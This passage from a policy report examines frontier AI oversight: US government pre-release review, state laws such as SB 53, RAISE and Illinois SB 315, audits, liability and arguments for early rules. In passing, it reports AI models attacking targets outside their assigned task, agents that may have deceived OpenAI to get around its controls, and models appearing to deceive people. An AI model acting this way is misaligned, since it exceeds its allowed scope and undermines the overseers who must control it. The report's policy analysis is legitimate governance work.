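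The messages on this list begin on June 25, about five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers for early access before they had finished the rules. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, although TecnoAndroid had reported that the framework itself wasn't classified. The government may have classified it later, or one account may be wrong.

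The case for secrecy is stronger for some records than for others. Attackers could use a list of trusted partners to identify organisations that have powerful models, and the government says it drew the names from companies' confidential customer lists. An explanation of the legal authority for the review seems much less likely to help attackers.

### How voluntary the review is

On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners, which it said was at the government's request. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the limited release.

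*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these events, together with the unpublished framework, amount to licensing, and that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. This is plausible, since a company that had just seen a competitor lose market access would think carefully before refusing a request. But the argument relies heavily on the order of events. OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government or thought that a short delay was sensible. The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate.

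The government's request clearly delayed GPT-5.6, but it is less clear whether a test result did. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned the request but didn't cite any finding about the model. Any of a bad score, general caution or political pressure could have caused the 13-day delay.

Critics worry most about political pressure. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving the government a say in early access could let it punish companies that clash with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election but not the other. There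 is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, outsiders would struggle to find out because the government hasn't published the list of trusted partners or the criteria for joining it.

The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the restriction and courts could review it. Congress might also be able to override it. This would give the executive branch more formal power than the June order does, but a company could ask a judge to examine the reasons for a formal restriction. That is difficult when the government has only made a request.

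### The American testing centre

The US testing centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since then.

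The centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department, has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which matters for a body this small. But the timing is unfortunate, because the centre no longer publishes its findings. When it did, outsiders could notice if its conclusions seemed softer than its evidence. They would now have trouble telling whether a White House office had influenced the results. Publishing a short summary of each test would make the new arrangement much less worrying.

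Congress has never authorised the centre, so each administration can reshape it with few constraints. A bipartisan draft bill would establish it in law and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre's standards would remain voluntary.

The June order gave the centre a small role in the new review. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and the Commerce Department is consulted through the centre's parent institute. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. Senators have since proposed a small budget increase.

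### The White House Accord

After a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Its four pledges include stronger internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to press reports at the time.

The Accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies. ABC News reported in November that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

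An external auditor would give each company another informed critic, who could take concerns to a board committee. OpenAI already has both in some form, and neither has to approve a release in advance. The Accord involves no government test and sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. The Accord alone wouldn't prevent a launch if a signatory's auditor found a serious problem the day before.

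### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers for early access and cannot stop a release either, but it publishes much more than the American centre, including the conditions under which it obtained its results on network attacks.

Test results are often published too late to influence the release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. On September 28 the institute reported on tests of an earlier version with cyber safeguards turned off. In simulations, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task unprompted, considerably more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, The Next Web reported. The institute may have told OpenAI before the launch, but customers adopting the model could not read the finding until 25 days after the release began. It would have helped them decide how much freedom to give the model on a company network.

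The United States has reportedly asked to test new models before the British institute does. If a developer sets aside 40 days for government testing and the United States uses 30, the institute has 10 left and may have to test a version that the developer has changed in response to the American results. The two governments could instead test at the same time. Two teams using different methods are less likely to miss the same danger, although a classified American benchmark would make it harder for them to compare findings.

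### Federal assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the order. Its main objection is that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Its first proposal would give the testing to federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These are non-profit organisations that do specialised work for government agencies. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use.

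These centres would be more independent of AI companies than an evaluator that needs the companies to invite it back. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work. Using them is acceptable if the main worry is a technical error, such as a benchmark that misses dangerous models, but it helps less if the worry is that the White House wants a particular answer. Publishing an unclassified summary of every assessment would help with both problems, since officials who overruled their own experts would have to do so in public.

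The Federation's second proposal is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the testing centre's parent institute, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. Criteria such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software would exclude political parties, and a small water company that met the published criteria could ask why officials had rejected it. The government wouldn't have to name the partners, so its objections to publishing customer lists wouldn't apply.

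Adding another assessor would take time and money. The Federation considers this manageable because these centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts. The centres would still have to fit their work into the order's 30 days.

### The American AI Security Act

On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make government review compulsory. The Commerce Department would write rules for covered models. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about each model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

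The bill would give the NSA 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check a model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill has gone to two House committees and isn't law.

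Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The lack of clearances matters because evaluators who can't see intelligence about attackers may test for the wrong things. The Federation's proposed research centres work with classified information, so Congress could combine the two ideas by having the centres test models for the NSA.

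To compare the order with the bill, suppose Alder's developer is ready to hand over the model on day 0. Alder helps novices in biology and is also good enough at hacking to cross the classified threshold. On day 20, government testers find a jailbreak that anyone could copy.

| Step | Under the June order | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Why the model is covered | Its cyber abilities; its biology results don't count | It meets the definition in the Commerce Department's rules |
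| Day 0 | The developer may give the government access | The developer must give the NSA access, with information about training, safety tests and release plans |
| What the government looks for | Advanced cyber abilities | Serious cyber threats, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Day 20 | Officials may warn the developer, which can ignore them | The NSA can recommend a repair, which the developer would generally have to make before release |
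| Day 30 | The developer can release the model to trusted partners | The review ends, or the NSA extends it |
| Day 60 | The order sets no further deadline | The developer can release the model if the NSA hasn't finished |

If Alder had been poor at hacking, the order wouldn't have covered it, but the bill would still require the NSA to look at its abilities in biology. The bill also links the test result to the release decision, because the developer would normally have to deal with the jailbreak first.

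If the developer retrains Alder to resist the jailbreak, though, the new version might count as a substantial modification and need another full review. The rules could avoid this by letting the NSA check only the repair. They would also need to cover models that change during the review, as Mythos Preview did between two British tests. By day 60 the NSA might be assessing a version that the developer no longer plans to release.

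### Deadlines and staff

The protection the bill provides would depend on whether the NSA could finish its reviews on time. Suppose five developers each submit six new or substantially modified models a year. The NSA would have an average of about 2.5 reviews under way at once if each took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. If each review occupied ten specialists, the agency would need 25 to 50 of them. A large intelligence agency could feasibly do this, though AI companies would also want these people. A body with CAISSI's budget would struggle, because 40 specialists at $250,000 each would use the whole $10 million and leave nothing for computing.

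If the NSA finished 80% of its reviews on time, developers could release six of the 30 models without a completed review. The models that most needed attention would be the most likely to be released this way, because the most capable models would probably take longest to test and worrying results need more checking than reassuring ones. A developer could also avoid a completed review by answering the NSA's questions slowly. Congress could prevent that by starting the 30 days only once the developer had supplied everything the law requires.

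If models instead had to wait for government approval, an understaffed agency could delay a harmless one for months, and an administration that disliked a company could block its products by doing nothing. With release by default, officials who want to stop a model have to meet a deadline and recommend something specific, which the company and the public can then dispute.

The harm from delay also depends on the model. A 30-day review does little harm if it runs alongside the company's own red-teaming, as Alder's could. It does more if the model would help defenders repair software flaws that attackers already know about, which is why the order's early access for trusted partners is useful. Under a compromise, if the review ran late, the developer could release the model to trusted partners only, and the NSA would get a short extension to justify a wider restriction before a judge. The agency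 would then have a reason to finish, and an unreviewed model wouldn't automatically become available to everyone if time ran out.

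## Legal duties, audits and liability

The American AI Security Act would let a government agency require repairs before a release, but it is still a bill. The laws that already apply, or will from January 2027, mostly require developers to disclose information or follow their own safety frameworks, and far fewer prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

Suppose Alder's red-teamers find a jailbreak that anyone could copy, and the developer releases the model anyway. If the law only requires disclosure, the developer complies by publishing an accurate summary of its tests. If the law requires the developer to follow its own framework, whether the release is lawful depends on what the developer promised in that framework. Only a duty not to release the model would make the release unlawful regardless of what the developer had published or promised.

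### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. The American state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve most of their duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

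California's SB 53 came before the New York and Illinois laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing one core template. The last column covers the federal FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican and Democratic representatives introduced in July 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
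|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test? | Yes, including attacks on its own model | As its own framework provides | As its own framework provides | As its own framework provides | As its framework provides, subject to federal minimum rules |
| Must it act on the result? | Yes, it must reduce systemic risks | It must follow its framework | It must follow its framework | It must follow its framework | It must follow its framework; the largest developers must also answer a licensed verifier |
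| Who sees the result? | The European Commission's AI Office | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary; an auditor sees more | The public, the Commerce Department and, for the largest developers, the verifier |
| Can a regulator stop the release? | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | Not because of risk | Not because of risk | Yes, if the catastrophic risk is imminent |
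| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| From when? | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | One year after enactment for most duties |

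The European rules are the only ones in force that directly require testing. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives the details. A signatory sets its own criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the model meets the criteria. It then gives the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable, but it doesn't need the office's approval before release.

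The penalties also differ greatly. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer, which earns about $1.4 million a day. If delaying a model by a month would cost such a company $40 million, the fine alone gives it little reason to wait. The European maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million.

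Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern those who check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. Neither version would have required the state to approve each model.

### New York's abandoned ban

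New York came closest to imposing a general duty not to release a dangerous model. The RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through a model committing serious crimes on its own. The New York State Senate's earlier text also required developers to describe in detail how they tested for this risk.

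Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that a duty not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards was "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe the risks. A company may have to hold back a finished model under the first duty, but under the second it can release the model as long as it documents the risks.

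Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed in March 2026 replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, doesn't contain the ban. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The earlier version had allowed court orders against developers and penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, PYMNTS reported.

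Hochul's objection has some merit, since Alder's developer couldn't learn from the word "unreasonable" whether a 12-point gap was too large. But courts already apply reasonableness standards to doctors, drivers and manufacturers, and their decisions gradually clarify those standards. New York could also have kept the ban and told a regulator to publish guidance. Without the ban, a developer can accurately describe a dangerous model, follow a weak framework and lawfully release the model under the act.

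The final act sets one condition for release. From 2027, a large developer can't deploy a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and paying its share of the regulator's costs. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the scheme and can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could use this power to ask for better evidence, such as the number of test runs behind a reported result.

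### From legal duty to company procedure

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is its framework under both the Californian and European rules, shows how a company turns these duties into routine work.

| What the rules cover | OpenAI's procedure | What OpenAI still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Three tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Whether the evidence puts a model in a tier |
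| Acceptance of risk | No deployment above acceptable risk unless further protections reduce it enough | How much risk is acceptable |
| Outside assessors | The company "may" ask outside experts for input | Whether to ask |
| Reports on models | A model report, with a decision every six months on whether to update it for the most capable models | Whether a model has changed materially |
| Incidents | Staff assess and investigate each incident, then check whether the law requires a report | Whether the incident meets the legal definition |
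| Upkeep | A review of the whole framework at least every 12 months | Which changes it needs |

The legal definitions cover much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. A model that poses no severe risk under OpenAI's framework could therefore still need attention under the legal document.

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model above acceptable risk creates a limited legal duty not to release, because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. But since the framework doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk, the state would probably have to show that OpenAI had itself judged the risk unacceptable, or had not made the judgement honestly. A message from a safety adviser calling the risk unacceptable would be useful evidence, though leadership could reply that it had considered the advice and disagreed.

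Enforcing a company's promises also gives it a reason to promise less. OpenAI can't easily break a statement that it "may" consult outsiders. If Alder's developer commits to delaying release until it has closed every jailbreak that novices can copy, it could be fined for releasing the model early. The same release would probably be lawful if the developer had said only that it would "take red-teaming into account". Anthropic's former pledge to pause would have been an unusually clear commitment for a state to enforce, though there is no evidence that the company dropped it because of California's law.

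Regulators could counter this incentive by setting minimum commitments. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set them within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

### Audits of compliance and audits of adequacy

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from self-reporting by developers to independent verification.

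Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

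The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority to carry out its safety duties. This could be the most useful part of the audit, because published frameworks seldom make clear who can veto a release and an auditor can ask the people involved.

However, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework was good enough. Suppose Alder's developer commits in its framework to one round of red-teaming before release. It commissions the round, learns of the copyable jailbreak, reports the finding accurately and releases the model. The auditor could truthfully report full compliance. The audit is also annual, so a report completed in November might be the first outside check on a model that customers had used since February.

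Even a good auditor will struggle to find suitable standards. Illinois asks for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", but Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrow systems. Auditors can use ordinary methods to check whether a test took place, but they have much less guidance for judging whether it was hard enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require both kinds of audit. Large developers would need a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers, meaning those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, would also need a review by an independent verification organisation. The Commerce Department would license these organisations to judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, including for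 internal use.

The verifier would report to the government and the company simultaneously, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendation, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that response was adequate. By day 30, the company would have to send the government a report that included the verifier's opinion. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. Voluntary agreements between developers and evaluators don't guarantee evaluators a fixed timetable for disputing a company's reasoning.

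None of this has to happen before a release. But if the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The secretary would have to describe the danger and say what would end the suspension, and a final order would also need written findings. This power suits emergencies better than ordinary uncertain cases, because a 3% chance that a model could help somebody build a weapon next year might not count as imminent.

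The bill also defines safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers 100 units of benefit and 90 units of expected harm, and a safeguard costing 2 units would prevent 80 units of that harm. The model would pass without the safeguard, because 100 is more than 90. A better rule would also require developers to take precautions that cost much less than the harm they prevent.

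Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the verifiers, yet the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main remaining pressure on verifiers would be the risk of losing their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

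### Reports from inside the company

An annual audit can miss what an employee noticed on a particular afternoon, so the state laws also cover incident reports and whistleblowers.

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Under both states' laws, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground unless somebody was hurt. It might have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control of a frontier model would count. That would produce more reports, but a failure that hurts nobody can still show that a company's controls don't work.

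In Illinois, a developer can't punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates. They must share reports with officers and directors every quarter, so a board could hear about a warning that the chief executive had dismissed. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

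Illinois's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to certain people, such as state or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Outside evaluators aren't on the list of people they can report to, and California's list is similar. These rules would therefore probably not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, even if everything he said about his dismissal from OpenAI was true. Illinois could fix this by adding auditors and approved evaluators to its list. New York's final text doesn't protect whistleblowers, although an earlier version prohibited retaliation, according to the National Law Review.

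### A written warning in court

Neither New York nor Illinois lets an injured person sue a developer for violating its frontier AI law. Both states leave existing legal remedies in place, so victims would usually rely on ordinary liability law, especially negligence. A person suing for negligence generally has to show that the developer owed them reasonable care and that its failure to take that care caused their injury.

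A recorded test result can strongly affect the second step. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that closing Alder's jailbreak would cost $2 million and that an attack would cause $1 billion in damage. Before red-teaming, the developer reasonably believes the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is $100,000. Afterwards, it estimates the chance at 1 in 100, so the expected harm is $10 million. Because of the red-teamers' report, releasing the model without the repair would now be careless under Hand's test.

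The report would also help a victim answer the argument that a criminal, not the developer, caused the harm. Courts often ask whether the developer could have foreseen the criminal's conduct. PYMNTS reported that the original RAISE Act would have held a developer responsible for someone else's misuse only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. A red-team exercise that simulated the same attack would be strong evidence that it was foreseeable. If the team had also tried a filter that worked, that would help show the harm was preventable.

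A company might therefore decide that it is safer not to know. Wendy Wagner made this argument about toxic chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Victims must normally prove that a product harmed them, so a manufacturer that never studies its product can leave them without the evidence they need.

Not knowing about a danger isn't a complete defence, because negligence also covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered. Leading AI developers routinely test for weapons-related abilities, so a developer that didn't would look careless to a jury. But a victim would still have to convince the jury that testing would have found the danger.

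Developers could also try to keep test results out of court by having lawyers commission the most sensitive tests and then claiming that the results are legally privileged. This would also hide the results from outside evaluators such as METR, whose access at Anthropic doesn't extend to privileged information.

### Mandatory tests, safe harbours and insurance

Liability can discourage a useful test. Suppose Alder has a hidden flaw with a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A test would find it, and a $20 million repair would halve the chance of harm. Victims would win 20% of cases if the developer hadn't tested, and 80% if it had found the flaw and ignored it. If it had made the repair, they would win 50% by arguing that the repair wasn't good enough.

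| Legal rule | No test | Test, no repair | Test and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $20 million | $80 million | $45 million |
| Failing to test counts as heavily as ignoring a warning | $80 million | $80 million | $45 million |
| Strict liability, under which the developer always pays for harm | $100 million | $100 million | $70 million |

These figures are the developer's expected costs, excluding the cost of the test. Under ordinary negligence, not testing is cheapest for the developer, even though a $20 million repair would prevent $50 million in expected harm. Under either of the other rules, testing and repairing is cheapest. The example depends on the assumed chances of winning, which nobody knows for AI.

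Mandatory testing prevents developers from choosing to remain ignorant of risks. In the example, an ordinary negligence rule is then enough to make the repair worthwhile, because it costs $45 million instead of $80 million. Wagner favoured a related solution, in which the law would presume that a product caused the harm if its manufacturer had not done basic safety testing. Neither approach ensures a good test, so a court or regulator would still have to examine elicitation and the number of runs.

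Requiring disclosure without requiring tests could even discourage testing. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell modelled companies that choose how much to learn about their products. In their model, companies sometimes investigated more when disclosure was voluntary, because they could keep quiet about bad results. The state laws come fairly close to requiring disclosure alone, since developers must publish summaries of their assessments but can largely decide which assessments to do. The duty to follow a published framework reduces the problem if the framework promises specific tests.

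**Strict liability** makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so victims don't need to prove what it knew. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A reasonable objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they might hold back models that would do more good than harm. A company also can't pay more than it has. If Alder's developer could pay only $200 million, skipping the test would cost it $20 million under strict liability, while testing and repairing would cost $30 million.

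The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence. A company can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but not by showing that it didn't look for the defect.

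**Safe harbours** protect a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from the audit law, would create one. A state senator proposed it in February 2026. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency, could count as compliance.

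Supporters can argue that this rule makes liability predictable and rewards openness. But it could also give developers more reason to avoid testing. The bill would excuse carelessness, and skipping a test might count only as carelessness, whereas ignoring a clear written warning from that test might count as recklessness. The protection would be easier to defend if, to qualify, developers had to run specified tests, report the results and fix the problems they found. As first introduced, California's SB 813 would have tied a defence in lawsuits to certification by an approved private body, so its value would have depended on how demanding that body was.

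Insurance can help when a developer is too small to pay for the harm it might cause. In the example, an insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion under strict liability would need to charge about $100 million in premiums for the unrepaired model and $50 million for the repaired one. Spending $20 million on the repair would then cut the developer's premiums by $50 million. The insurer would also have a reason to demand good tests.

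Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Insurers have little experience of losses from frontier AI, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers would probably cap payouts, and one with a $500 million cap would have no financial reason to worry about losses above it. The US nuclear industry combines compulsory private insurance with a shared industry fund and a legal limit on liability. A similar arrangement for AI would compensate more victims, but the limit on liability would weaken each developer's reason to prevent the worst accidents.

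### Enforcement so far

Most of these rules are too new to have been tested. New York and Illinois can't penalise anyone under their laws until January 2027, and Illinois can't enforce its framework and audit requirements until a year later. The FRONTIER Act went to committee in the House on July 23, 2026, and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Federal legislation could also limit the state laws soon after they take effect. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The draft would have left ordinary liability law in place. Illinois can itself designate a federal law that developers may follow instead of the state's, if the federal duties on audits and incident reports are at least roughly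 as strict.

The European Commission has sent developers requests for information. Since August it has been able to fine a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, though a request isn't a finding that the company broke the law. The Commission can also use the answers to check a model report against the company's own records, which outsiders can't do.

The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into leading AI developers. The agency enforces general rules against unfair and deceptive business practices, not the state AI laws. It could act against a company that misled customers about its safety testing, but a company that honestly described a dangerous model would be harder to act against.

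California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, is the most direct challenge by a state so far. Its allegations about loss of control were still unproven in December. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek internal test reports and messages about them, and a court might have to decide how much a recorded warning should count against the company that commissioned the test.

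## Arguments for and against acting before a crisis

Lawsuits usually come after the damage. People who want binding rules on testing in place before a disaster happens make five main arguments, and each has a serious counterargument.

### Proof, speed and permanence

Waiting for conclusive evidence may mean waiting for the disaster itself:

1. Some harms from AI would be so large that governments need to prevent even the first one.
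2. The only evidence that would convince everybody is the harm itself.
3. Governments that wait for that evidence will therefore act too late.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth flight. Its nine earlier successes were consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight, even though they looked reassuring.

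Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reply that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Without some standard of evidence, the same reasoning would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster. The second premise is also too strong, because a laboratory trial or a simulated cyberattack can reveal part of a danger before it hurts anyone. But tests provide this evidence only if developers run them well and share the results, so this objection supports early rules on testing more than it supports waiting.

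Speed provides another argument for starting early:

1. Laws take years to pass and apply.
2. AI's abilities grow substantially in that time.
3. A government that starts legislating once a danger is clear will therefore end up regulating much more capable models than those that alarmed it.

If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates, it will grow 64-fold during a two-year legislative process. This figure is very sensitive to the doubling time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, which would give two-year increases of about 11 and 28 times. Two years is also optimistic for a major law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its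 duties for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025. But a model that can complete tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous, because the harm also depends on safeguards and on attackers and defenders, who may be using the same models.

Fast progress also makes early rules outdated. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. Legislators can partly avoid this dilemma by deciding early who may demand tests and stop a release, and leaving the tests to a body that can revise them quickly.

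Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others:

1. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied.
2. A developer that delays a release can still go ahead later.
3. If tests leave serious doubt about such a release, delay is therefore the safer mistake.

This is a good argument for strict rules on open weights and security, but a weaker one for strict rules on hosted models, which the developer can restrict or withdraw. Delay can also do permanent harm, since patients can die waiting for a treatment. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before it became curable.

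### Rules made in advance and rules made in a crisis

The fourth argument is about self-interest:

1. Before a test, nobody knows which company a strict rule will hurt.
2. Afterwards, a company with a worrying result has a finished model and a strong reason to read the rule generously.
3. Companies and governments should therefore agree on the rule before they know the result.

Companies have loosened rules they set in advance. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI began rewriting its thresholds as its models approached them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes promises that somebody might have made in 2020, such as pausing AI development if models appeared to deceive people. Models have since met or nearly met those conditions, but development continued. Nobody made those promises, and some of the conditions would have been poor reasons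 to stop all development. Still, people may have grown used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. These examples suggest that someone other than the developer needs to enforce such rules.

The last argument concerns the quality of legislation:

1. After a disaster, legislators face pressure to act quickly against its most visible cause.
2. Rules written that way often miss other dangers or cost more than they need to.
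3. Legislators should therefore work out the rules beforehand.

Fist and colleagues fear that a backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Emergency planning provides some support for this concern. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities the country needed.

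A strict law may be able to pass only during a crisis, when opposition to it is weaker. Legislators can also draft a law early and enact it once a crisis comes, as the United States did with its drug law of 1962.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors also prescribed it for nausea in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide. The company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961.

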